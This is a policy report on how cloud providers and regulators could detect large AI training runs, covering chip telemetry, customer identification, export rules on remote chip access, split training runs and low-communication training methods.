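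Measurements inside the server are the closest a provider can get to counting the computations performed. Accelerators contain performance counters, which record events such as the number of instructions executed, and some providers already collect data on core utilisation and memory traffic. With these data, a provider can measure utilisation instead of assuming it, and can sometimes rule out a hidden training run by an honest tenant. If the chips in the example averaged 15 per cent of their peak speed over the lease, which is plausible for a chatbot with little traffic at night, they performed at most 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP of any kind, too few for a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP. High utilisation is less conclusive because a busy chatbot also produces it, so the provider then needs a classifier to distinguish the chatbot from a training run. The operator can falsify the readings, and so can a bare-metal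 tenant if the readings pass through the operating system that the tenant controls.

A customer's code and data would usually show whether it is training a model, since training code updates the model's weights. Providers do not normally look at either. Their terms allow access only with the customer's permission, to keep the cluster working, or when the law requires it. Heim and colleagues consider routine inspection unacceptable and hope that secure hardware will eventually let customers prove selected facts about their work without revealing the rest. Even a provider that was free to inspect the code would have to confirm that it was the code that ran.

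### The case for giving providers a regulatory role

Heim and colleagues argue that governments should use these records, with the provider acting as an intermediary between the regulator and the AI company. Large training runs need large data centres, which few firms can supply, and each of those firms typically serves several AI companies. A regulator would therefore have fewer organisations to deal with, and could use the size of each lease to identify the customers that deserve attention. Governments already rely on banks and airlines in this way. Banks keep records of their customers and report suspicious payments, and airlines check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them.

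As a record keeper, a cloud provider would only have to retain information that it mostly collects already. These records may be useful long after a lease ends. If a powerful model of unknown origin appeared, investigators could search old billing records for leases large enough to have trained it.

Heim and colleagues outline how a provider could use its records to verify what customers do. The provider first lists the hardware configurations it sells that could train a frontier model efficiently. It then runs or simulates known workloads on them to learn which measurements distinguish one kind of work from another. A customer who wants such a configuration has to prove its identity and declare what it will do. The provider checks the declaration against its measurements and investigates further when the result is uncertain. The tenant in the example would declare a chatbot, and the provider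 would ask it to explain a month of steady, synchronised activity across 4,000 servers. The provider would contact the government only if it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, so most customers' measurements would never leave the company.

Providers can also enforce rules, because they control the machines. They could refuse to supply enough chips for a reportable run until the customer proved that it had notified the government, or they could slow, pause or end a lease. Heim and colleagues want to keep this power separate from verification. A government may have intelligence that the provider lacks, and a violation that the provider finds may call for a fine rather than a shutdown. Wrongly pausing the example lease would waste about $2.2 million of rent a day and leave the tenant's users without their chatbot. A provider that had to act on an unreliable classifier would soon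 face claims for damages, so the scheme needs the appeals process that the paper proposes.

### Objections

Customers may object that measurements of their machines are confidential even if nobody reads their code. The timing and size of a training run are valuable secrets, and some of the largest cloud companies develop competing models. Heim and colleagues reply that providers already collect much of this information, that their scheme concerns a small number of large companies rather than private individuals, and that privacy law generally protects companies' data less strictly than personal data. This is a good answer to concerns about providers, which have the measurements anyway, but it is less reassuring about governments, which would gain a new source of information about foreign companies.

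That problem is worst across borders. European courts have struck down two agreements on transferring personal data to the United States, and Chinese law obliges companies to assist state intelligence work. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based, which would then share some information with the US government. This might work between the United States and Europe, but it would not help Chinese customers of American providers or American customers of Chinese providers.

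Cost is a smaller concern for leases of this size. Spending $1 million to check the example tenant would add 0.5 per cent to a $200 million contract. Small providers would find it harder to build the necessary tools, and a heavy compliance burden could leave the market to the largest companies. The paper proposes limiting providers' duties to frontier-scale customers and having public bodies set standards and support open-source tools.

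Customers could also move to a country with looser rules. Heim and colleagues therefore regard international coordination as essential, and point to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets common standards against money laundering. They also describe a "club" in which countries would have to supervise their cloud providers in order to buy advanced chips. They acknowledge that this could hurt American chip companies and that it depends on the United States and its allies keeping their lead in chip manufacturing. The US export rule of November 2026 applies a similar idea without an international agreement. Its conditions apply to American-controlled chips in data centres anywhere in the world, so a tenant can escape them only by using other chips.

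None of this helps much when the provider is also the developer. Heim and colleagues would treat a company's internal use like a customer's, so that it could not avoid the rules by leasing to itself. They also suggest licences for providers, a registry of chip sales, spot checks, and limits on the partnerships that create the strongest reasons to collude. A registry and spot checks would provide evidence from outside the company. The other measures would make cheating riskier, but the regulator would still depend on the company's own records.

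### Finding out who the customer is

Records of chips and hours are of limited use if nobody knows who rented the chips. Customer identification, often called "know your customer" (KYC), is meant to link an account to a real person or company. A basic check covers legal names, identity documents, company details, and the source of payment. For large leases, Heim and colleagues recommend something closer to the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the customer. This is practical because few customers can pay for 32,000 accelerators.

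A shell company can pass the basic check without lying. Suppose a company registered in Singapore three months ago signs the lease, and it has a genuine director and bank account. Its documents are all in order, but the provider doesn't know who will use the chips. In a beneficial-ownership check, the provider traces the customer's shareholders through each holding company to find the people or companies that ultimately own or control it. This might show that the Singapore company belongs to an AI developer that could not have obtained the lease under its own name.

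The check can fail if a nominee holds the shares for someone else, or if the real controller exerts influence through a loan or supply contract. Heim and colleagues also warn that AI tools can generate convincing images of identity documents and might do the same for business papers. A provider with a tenant this large can reduce the risk by consulting company registries and banks directly instead of relying on the tenant's copies.

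Resellers can also make it harder to identify who is using the chips. A cloud company may rent the 32,000 chips from the operator and then lease them to somebody else. The operator can trace all of the reseller's owners and still not learn who is using the machines, because the user is the reseller's customer. To find out, the operator needs a contract that obliges the reseller to identify its customers, and some way to check the answer. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), existing agreements for computing capacity may not give suppliers and operators the information that US rules now require about their customers' customers.

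A tenant whose identity is verified can still train a model in secret, so providers also need to check how the compute is used. Identification mainly makes penalties credible. A $2 billion fine does not deter a shell company with no assets, but it may deter the developer behind it if the verifier knows who that is. Identification also helps a provider notice that several accounts belong to the same company, which matters when a tenant splits a training run among them.

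### Laws that count training compute

Several laws impose duties based on the amount of computation used. Most place those duties on the developer that trains the model, not on the cloud provider that rents out the chips.

| Rule | Who must act | Threshold | Check on actual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, until January 2025 | Developers and owners of large clusters reported to the government | 10^26 FLOP for a training run; 10^20 operations per second for a cluster | The order specified no method |
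| EU AI Act | Developers notify the European Commission | More than 10^25 FLOP of training compute | The Commission can demand documents and evaluate models |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers publish safety information and report serious incidents | More than 10^26 FLOP, with further duties for companies above $500 million in revenue | No duty on cloud providers to confirm compute use |
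| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers publish safety information and report serious incidents | More than 10^26 FLOP | No duty on cloud providers to confirm compute use |
| US remote-access rule, since November 2026 | Chip suppliers and data centre operators obtain licences | Capacity equal to about 750 H100s for companies from China and other listed countries | Suppliers ask about the identity and ownership of customers |

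Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, came closest to the system that Heim and colleagues have in mind. It required developers to report their large training runs, and anyone with a sufficiently large cluster to report its location and computing power. But the cluster threshold was too high to cover every cluster capable of a reportable run. At 10^15 operations per second for each H100, it corresponded to 100,000 chips, about three times the 32,000 in the example. The government would have had no report of that cluster, even though it could complete a reportable run in 90 days.

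Under the same order, the Department of Commerce proposed in January 2024 to require US cloud providers to verify the identity of all their foreign customers, including beneficial owners, and report any that trained large models with potentially dangerous capabilities. Foreign resellers of US cloud services would also have had to identify their customers. Critics thought the identity checks would do little against cyberattacks and would harm privacy and the competitiveness of US providers. The department had not adopted the proposal when Trump revoked the order. The revocation left in place a January 2021 order on foreign hackers' use of US cloud services, which also called for identity checks.

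The proposal would not have covered domestic tenants, partly because the government has less legal authority over them. Heim and colleagues explain that the president has wide emergency powers over transactions with foreigners. For domestic companies, the order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government request information but gives it no clear way to verify the answers. They conclude that a full system would probably need new legislation from Congress.

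The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold. Under Articles 51 and 52, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or learning that it will. The example cluster would pass the threshold after nine days of training. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that fail to comply. It still relies on developers to notify it, because the Act does not require cloud providers to report large leases. The Act also applies to models offered in Europe, so a tenant that trained a model elsewhere and kept it off the European market would not have to notify the Commission.

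California's SB 1047 would have required the operator of a large cluster to identify any customer that bought enough compute to train a covered model, and to assess whether the customer intended to do so. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. SB 53, which he signed a year later, does not cover cluster operators, and neither does New York's law. Both states can punish a developer that fails to meet its obligations, but a tenant hiding a training run will not report it, and neither law gives the state a way to learn of it from the company that rented out the chips.

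### Renting controlled chips abroad

Governments' strongest requirements for suppliers and data centres to examine their customers are in export law. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operate. For years, however, it appeared to be legal for them to rent such chips in another country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, had advised that supplying computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this advice as widely cited. An October 2023 rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), it did not expressly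 mention computing services.

The Shanghai start-up INF Tech gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia accelerators by renting servers in Indonesia, according to Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, a Polish article that relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal. The deal involved 32 of Nvidia's GB200 systems and was reportedly worth about $100 million. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after it had found its Chinese customer. If each chip has the computing capacity of 2.25 H100s, the systems had about a sixth of the capacity of the example cluster.

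This was rental rather than smuggling because, according to Telepolis, the chips stayed in Indonesia and the operator knew who its customer was. The customer could not have bought the chips but appeared free to rent them, and American lawmakers responded by trying to change the law. The same article mentions allegations that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their models on Nvidia chips in rented South-East Asian data centres. That would also count as rental if the operators knew who the tenants were and what they were using the chips for.

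Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company, is a more serious case because it involves suspected concealment. Megaspeed rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia, and US authorities suspect it of also diverting chips to China. According to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and requested records from Nvidia in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month. US agents and Singaporean police later carried out on-site checks, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Singapore and Malaysia say they are investigating whether servers or chips routed through Malaysia were sent elsewhere in breach of declarations or rules. These investigations do not prove that Megaspeed broke the law.

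The rental business and the suspected diversion would leave different evidence. An operator's customer records can reveal a Chinese tenant but cannot show that a chip has left the building. An inspector has to count the machines or track their location to establish that. Nvidia has said it will require some cloud providers outside the United States to use its location technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Neither method would show whether a chip that stayed in place was training a model or serving one.

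### The remote-access rule of November 2026

In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of certain chips, such as Nvidia's H200. It requires the buyer to have rigorous procedures against unauthorised remote access, and the applicant to list any remote users from eight countries, including China and Russia. In the same month the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 (CM Trade Law, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill would give the bureau explicit power to control remote use of an item if that use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It had not passed the Senate by mid-November, and in December some lawmakers wanted to attach it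 and related proposals to the annual defence bill.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that the supplier knows will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

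The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores roughly 1,000 × 16, or 16,000, so the threshold equals 750 H100s. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) gives the same figure, citing TechCrunch. The INF Tech systems would be about seven times the threshold, and the example cluster more than 40 times. In 90 days, 750 H100s could perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP at the usual 40 per cent utilisation. The rule therefore covers clusters far too small to train a model of 10^26 FLOP in a reasonable time.

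It also defines the customer broadly. The capacity of several data centres is counted together if they share resources or workloads, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), and access through an intermediary counts as access. A non-Chinese tenant can also trigger the licence requirement if it trains or supplies models for a restricted company, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Otherwise, a Chinese developer could avoid the requirement by hiring another company to do its training. The operator therefore has to ask what a tenant will do with its finished model, which billing records cannot show.

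The chip supplier has to do most of the checking. It must ask whether a data centre's customers have owners in the restricted countries, and keep records of the data centre's own checks. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot protect itself by avoiding questions. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that a data centre's refusal or inability to provide the information is a warning sign. The supplier must also tell the buyer that serving restricted customers later will require a licence. These duties continue after the sale. The supplier checks identity and ownership, and the law firms describe no duty to measure the chips' workload.

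The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees an unusual risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports giving the product, quantity, destination, end users and ultimate parents. For these transactions, the reports are a partial version of the chip registry that Heim and colleagues proposed. They could help a verifier work out how many chips a company has in a country, and so how much computing its declarations should account for. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister has announced a similar duty for data centres there to disclose their accelerator imports and power use. The power figures would be particularly useful because a regulator could compare them with the electricity company's records.

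It is uncertain whether the rule will survive in this form. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the premise that it needed a new law to regulate computing services. A company challenging the rule in court can cite that support and the earlier advice. But the bureau presents the rule as a logical extension of existing controls, and the rule formally regulates the use of exported chips, which gives the bureau a stronger argument than if it had tried to regulate cloud services alone.

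The legality of past rentals is also disputed. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* interprets the bureau's position to be that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. This is hard to reconcile with the bureau's earlier advice. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reports that guidance from May 2026 reaffirmed that selling chips to Chinese companies abroad requires a licence, but also told legitimate data centre operators that they did not have to stop using chips already installed. Deals like INF Tech's therefore appear to have been lawful at the time.

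The rule does depend on what the chips are doing in one respect. Restricted companies may rent any amount of computing power without a licence if they use it exclusively for commercial recommender systems, the software that selects products in online shops and posts on social media. A company must file with the bureau to use this exclusion. A verifier cannot confirm the filing by checking the customer's identity, because the customer is openly Chinese and only the work is in question. Companies also train recommender systems on accelerators, so the verifier would have to distinguish that training from other kinds, not just show that the chips are training a model.

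## Training runs split across accounts and providers

A law that applies above 10^26 FLOP gives a developer a reason to make its training run look smaller. The developer could start training with one cloud provider, then move the partly trained model to another, so that neither hosts a run above the threshold. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call this compute structuring, a term they also use for altering a workload so that it no longer looks like training. They propose a detection method for cloud providers and argue that it would probably work. They base this on reasoning about what a training run needs and report no experiment.

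### Sequential runs, parallel runs and disguise

A developer can split a long run sequentially into shorter ones, each starting from the weights that the previous one produced. Seferis and Fist consider this the simplest and cheapest option because the training itself hardly changes. In the parallel form, clusters under different accounts or at different providers train at the same time and periodically exchange updates to produce one model. A developer can also disguise training as another workload, such as serving users or simulating the weather.

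The name comes from banking. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers make several smaller deposits instead. Banks respond by adding up each customer's deposits, and Seferis and Fist want cloud providers to do the same with compute. A split training run is easier to detect in one respect, because its parts have to pass on weights or exchange updates, which leaves a trace, while cash deposits need no contact with each other. But a cloud provider has to estimate how much computing a customer did and usually has nobody to report it to, whereas a bank knows exactly how much cash it received and has a legal duty to report it.

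### Flagging workloads and adding them up

One of Seferis and Fist's two algorithms examines each workload separately and compares its total compute, throughput (operations per second) and bandwidth between servers with thresholds. If the customer declares training, or all three quantities exceed their thresholds, the algorithm labels the workload "training". If only one or two do, the label is "potentially training", and if none does, "non-training". The compute threshold has to be well below the legal one because the aim is to catch fragments of a split training run. For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the paper suggests 10^24.

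The other algorithm checks whether a customer's flagged workloads could be parts of one run. It adds up workloads that run one after another, workloads that run in parallel and exchange more than a set amount of data, and mixtures of the two. If any combination's total reaches the legal threshold, or its throughput is too high, the algorithm marks the customer for inspection.

Suppose a developer rents 32,000 H100s from each of four providers in turn, for 27 days each. At the usual 40 per cent utilisation, each provider hosts a run of about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, well below 10^26. But each run is 30 times the threshold for flagging, and the four total 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The algorithm also counts workloads that customers have booked but not started, so it could catch the developer before the fourth run begins.

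It would also catch a company that trained four unrelated models of that size, because it adds up successive runs without evidence that they trained the same model. An inspector could then ask which weights each run started from, since an independent run normally starts from random weights and a continued run starts from the weights the previous run produced.

### The limit on throughput

A developer could try to avoid the sum by renting fewer chips for longer. Seferis and Fist therefore set the throughput limit so low that a run below it would take three or four years, by which time they expect other developers to have overtaken it. For 10^26 FLOP in three years:

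- Three years is about 9.5 × 10^7 seconds, so the limit is 10^26 ÷ (9.5 × 10^7) ≈ 1.06 × 10^18 FLOP per second.
- At 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second for each H100, that is about 2,600 chips.

The 32,000 chips in the running example exceed this limit by a factor of twelve. Splitting the run into shorter jobs doesn't change this, because a job that lasts an hour has the same throughput as one that lasts 90 days.

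Three years is a cautious choice. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, sees economic reasons to keep training runs below about nine months. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses a formula for the longest run worth starting:

T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I).

The three rates are the yearly growth in hardware performance per dollar, software efficiency and spending. When they are high, a developer that starts later on better chips will finish with a better model. At current rates, the formula gives a T of about 4.5 months. Rahman also considers a treaty that slows all three, which would raise T to about two years. A successful treaty would therefore make slow, small-scale cheating more attractive, though three years would still be long enough.

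The figure of 2,600 chips depends on several assumptions. If a provider assumes each chip runs at its full rated speed, the limit falls to about 1,060 H100s. At the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, with normal utilisation, the limit is about 260. Seferis and Fist also cite estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. To keep pace, a regulator would have to lower the limit from 2,600 chips to about 880 after one year.

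Such a low limit produces many false alarms. High throughput alone triggers an inspection, so an honest chatbot company with 32,000 chips would face one immediately. Seferis and Fist accept this because they expect inspections to involve only a few companies and fewer than ten providers. That is plausible for frontier training, but many more companies can supply 2,600 chips. For example, the Indonesian operator that rented servers to INF Tech provided the equivalent of about 5,000 H100s. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents. If all of them were in clusters just above the limit, there would be about 6,000 clusters to inspect. The real number is lower because many clusters are far larger, but it is probably still far more than a few inspectors could visit.

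### Can disguise only add activity?

Seferis and Fist argue that a tenant can add fake activity to a training run but cannot remove what the training needs. A run that would exceed the thresholds without the fake activity will still exceed them with it.

Disguising a training run does not reduce the number of operations its training method requires, or the throughput it needs to finish within three years. But a tenant can reduce the bandwidth it needs by switching to a training method that requires far less communication between servers. The algorithm would still label the workload "potentially training" based on its compute and throughput, so wrongly assuming that a tenant cannot reduce bandwidth does not defeat the scheme.

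Honest work exceeds the same thresholds, which is a more serious difficulty. The tenant need not get below them if it can make its training look like a busy chatbot to the inspector. The argument about added activity shows that the tenant will attract an inspection, but the inspection will catch it only if the inspector can tell training from serving on the machines themselves. The argument also assumes accurate measurements, which a dishonest operator would not supply.

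### One customer behind several names

The adding-up algorithm totals workloads by customer identity, so if four shell companies each rent the 32,000 chips for 27 days, it does not add their workloads together. Each company would still exceed the throughput limit, so inspectors might visit all four, but they would find runs of 3 × 10^25 FLOP that each appear legal. The method's reliability is therefore limited by how well the provider checks who owns its customers.

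Providers also have to share information to detect runs split between them. Seferis and Fist suggest that providers report large workloads to each other or to a central body, using codes instead of legal names to protect customers' privacy. Each customer would need the same code at every provider, or one developer would still look like several. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the United States, the EU and China would have to coordinate, and describe the main obstacle as political.

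A regulator with every provider's records could rely less on customer names by comparing all flagged workloads. It could look for clusters that exchange data, or for a run that starts soon after another stops elsewhere. Even 6,000 flagged clusters make only about 18 million pairs, which a computer can check quickly, so the difficulty is getting the records.

### Training with little communication

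Seferis and Fist identify one way for parallel runs to escape their method, which is to exchange almost no data during training. Conventional training exchanges far more, because each group of chips holds a copy of the model, works on its own share of the training data and combines its results with the other groups' after every step. Epoch AI calculates that training the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 this way over home internet connections would take 5,000 years.

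DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, reduces the traffic by letting each site work alone for many steps. All M sites start a round with the same weights θ. After H steps, site m has its own weights θ_m, and the system averages the changes:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θ_m).

It then uses Δ to update the shared model, and the next round begins. Because the sites communicate once every H steps, total traffic falls by a factor of H. The original 2023 experiments used values of H up to 500 with only a small loss in performance.

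Later versions reduce the burden further. Streaming DiLoCo sends the model in fragments at different times, while training continues. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) lets sites train without waiting for each other. A central program merges updates from the sites that are ready, and a site that fails can rejoin later. Other methods send only the largest changes, at very low numerical precision.

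Seferis and Fist reply that even a thousandfold reduction would leave a frontier run exchanging a conspicuous amount of data. For the one-trillion-parameter model in the running example:

- One copy of the weights at 2 bytes each is 2 terabytes.
- If the sites synchronise 200 times, each sends 400 terabytes and receives as much.

Over 90 days, 400 terabytes is an average of about 51 megabytes per second, or 0.4 gigabits per second, which is ordinary for a data centre. The chatbot declared for the 32,000 chips would exchange 200 terabytes of text at full capacity, and encryption and formatting would increase that volume several-fold. A provider would therefore have trouble spotting the synchronisation from volume alone, unless the site was too small for its chatbot to plausibly have enough users to explain the traffic.

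A cheater would probably need more than 200 synchronisations. With batches the size of DeepSeek-V3's, the run would take about 270,000 steps, so 200 synchronisations would leave the sites working alone for 1,350 steps at a time, well beyond the 500 in the original experiments. Compressing the updates can offset the extra traffic from synchronising more often. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) synchronised every 30 steps but compressed each update more than 146-fold relative to 32-bit values, or about 73-fold relative to 16-bit ones. With the same settings on the larger model, each site would send about 250 terabytes over 9,000 rounds.

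These figures are a problem for the algorithm's data threshold. Seferis and Fist would set it by multiplying a frontier model's size by the number of updates, then reducing the result by a few orders of magnitude. Conventional training of the example model would exchange 2 terabytes 270,000 times, or 540,000 terabytes. Dividing that by 1,000 gives a threshold of 540 terabytes, which would miss both of the runs above. Dividing it by 10,000 gives 54 terabytes, which would catch them if providers can see which clusters are exchanging data. In the Covenant run, however, participants uploaded their updates to a commercial storage service, and the others downloaded them from there. A provider that saw only the total traffic to outside services would also flag many legitimate chatbots at 54 terabytes.

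Seferis and Fist expect the exchanges to occur at regular intervals, which would give the provider a pattern to look for. Early DiLoCo fit that description, but Douillard, Rush and colleagues divided their models into 24 fragments and sent one at every step, which turns occasional bursts into a fairly steady stream. Rahman thinks operators could make such traffic follow almost any pattern without slowing the training, and he rates the effectiveness of monitoring by internet providers as very low. But he is considering small hidden sites, whereas a cloud provider already knows how many chips lie behind each connection and can at least ask what the traffic is for.

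The paper also assumes that training runs normally exchange no data with the outside world, so it treats any run that does as suspicious. That assumption was already doubtful for models that learn to use the web. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it would train frontier models without internet access, and it built an offline collection of web pages for them to use instead, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. If other developers follow, outside traffic will become a better warning sign. It will still help little against a tenant that claims to run a chatbot, because providers expect chatbots to have outside traffic.

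### How large these runs have become

Seferis and Fist doubted that low-communication training would scale. When they assessed it, the published experiments covered models of up to about a billion parameters, trained on four servers of eight chips each. Much larger runs have followed. Lidin and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter model with about 20 participants at a time, connected by ordinary internet links, and the chips spent about 94.5 per cent of the time computing. *Agora*, a 2026 report on another open run, describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained between 14 May and 23 June.

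| Run | Published or trained | Parameters and tokens | Training compute | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion; 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Epoch AI |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion; 1.2 trillion | About 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP (from 6ND) | Lidin and colleagues |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion; 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | Rahman |
| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 8 billion; 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP | *Agora* |

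Rahman, writing in spring 2026, calls Covenant-72B the largest published run based on DiLoCo. On several benchmarks, it roughly matched Llama 2 70B, a 2023 Meta model trained conventionally on almost twice as many tokens.

The small scale of decentralised runs is therefore only partly reassuring. Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4, the largest training run known to Epoch AI at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. But legal thresholds stay fixed while frontier runs grow. Covenant-72B would have needed about 200 times as much compute to reach 10^26 FLOP, and only 20 times as much to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the compute used in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training, though it doubted that such projects could gather enough chips to catch up this decade. The latest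 figures suggest slower growth, since Covenant-72B used less than twice the compute of Consilience.

The shortage of chips limits a paying tenant less than a project that relies on outside participants. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes distributed runs, which one developer spreads over several clusters, from decentralised runs, in which many participants pool their hardware, and warns that both increase the risk of compute structuring. Covenant-72B relied on outside participants, who earned rewards for contributing compute and had about 160 chips between them at any time. A tenant with $200 million to spend can rent 32,000 chips and needs only a few large sites.

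Google's work is better evidence about that case. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the company trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In separate tests with eight sites, models of up to 9 billion parameters scored about as well as conventionally trained ones. Epoch AI is less optimistic, citing experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. On that estimate, the $200 million run would cost about $300 million. Nobody has published a test on a trillion-parameter model, so the penalty at that size is unknown.

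Rahman's simulations suggest that a well-funded developer could exceed every existing compute threshold using only sites too small for any proposed reporting rule, at a cost that rises steeply with the size of the run. The experiments behind his estimates used at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, and he extrapolates up to 300-fold in model size. He thinks the best countermeasures are a registry of chips and their locations, rewards for whistleblowers, surprise inspections and ordinary financial investigation. Many small sites need more hardware and staff than one large cluster, which means more purchases to trace and more people who might report the run. A tenant that split the run across four large leases would avoid most of that exposure, but four providers would examine its identity and payments.

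Developers may have legitimate reasons to split a run, so splitting alone is not evidence of cheating. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes it as a way for large companies to get round limits on the electricity available at any one place. *Pooling Europe's compute*, a RAND report by Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026), presents it as a way to combine European data centres and recommends that the EU's AI Office monitor its development. A regulator that required developers to declare every site used in a run could treat undeclared traffic between clusters as suspicious without penalising developers that split their runs openly.

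Reinforcement learning creates a harder case, because some sites in the run may do no training at all. In INTELLECT-2, another decentralised project, more than 800 machines generated attempts at problems, and other machines used the results to update the model. Epoch AI reports that the generating machines used four times as much compute as the training ones. If a developer split a run this way between two providers, one would host 80 per cent of the compute and see only inference on its chips. To discover that the work was part of a training run, that provider would have to find out who received the outputs.

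## Recognising training from chip telemetry

Under Seferis and Fist's thresholds, an inspector would have to visit most large clusters and tell training runs from busy chatbots. Rahman and Tajdari warn that the defence against split runs fails if tenants can pass training off as other work. They try to tell training from other work using telemetry, the readings a chip reports about itself, such as power draw and memory use. Researchers call this workload classification, which means inferring what kind of work a machine is doing from measurements, without looking at the customer's code or data.

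### The trace of a training step

Training repeats one cycle many thousands of times. In each cycle, the chips run a forward and backward pass, exchange gradients (the corrections each chip has computed for the weights) and update the weights. Because the cycles are similar, power and utilisation rise and fall in a regular rhythm, with dips when chips wait for each other. Serving a model is less regular because requests vary in length and arrive whenever users send them. For each request, the model reads the whole prompt at once, which keeps the arithmetic circuits busy, and then writes its answer one token at a time, which leaves them partly idle.

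Training also needs more memory than inference for a model of the same size. But full memory is only weak evidence of training, because a chatbot server fills the space left after loading the model with intermediate results from conversations in progress. The way memory fills up can be more revealing, since a training program usually allocates what it needs in its first few cycles and then keeps it.

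The size of the run affects how clearly the rhythm shows. The one-trillion-parameter run in the example needs about 270,000 cycles in 90 days, or one every 29 seconds, so a sensor that reports once a second would follow each cycle closely. A small model can finish several cycles a second, and the same sensor would show them as a flat line. Frontier runs could therefore be easier to recognise by their rhythm than small experiments suggest.

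### Covert mining as an earlier version of the problem

Security researchers faced a similar problem when criminals began mining cryptocurrency on other people's machines, as hackers did on Tesla's Amazon cloud account in 2018. In *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (2019), Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues tried to recognise mining from the performance counters in ordinary processors. They recorded 28 kinds of event, such as cache misses, ten times a second on two laptops. Each laptop either mined one of 11 cryptocurrencies or did one of 11 other demanding tasks, such as encoding video or simulating molecules.

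A random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, distinguished mining from other work with at least 99.9 per cent accuracy on both laptops. Five seconds of readings were enough. Accuracy was still at least 99.7 per cent when the Bitcoin samples came from a mining program that was not in the training data.

The method works because everyone who mines a given coin has to run the same hash function repeatedly. A miner could disguise this with extra calculations, but they would slow the hashing, and Gangwal and colleagues assume that the attacker wants to maximise profit. Training has no single function that identifies it, and it shares its forward pass with inference, the innocent alternative. Slower hashing also reduces a covert miner's income, whereas a tenant that wants a valuable model may gladly accept slower training in order to disguise it.

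Gangwal and colleagues mention MineGuard, another system for detecting mining, which is designed for cloud infrastructure. Their own method would be awkward to use there because a profile from one type of processor did not work on another. A cloud provider with several generations of accelerators would have to collect new examples from each generation.

### Nine readings a second

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia's management software provides on all recent Nvidia chips: processor utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the link between the chip and its host computer. Collecting them once a second does not measurably slow the work.

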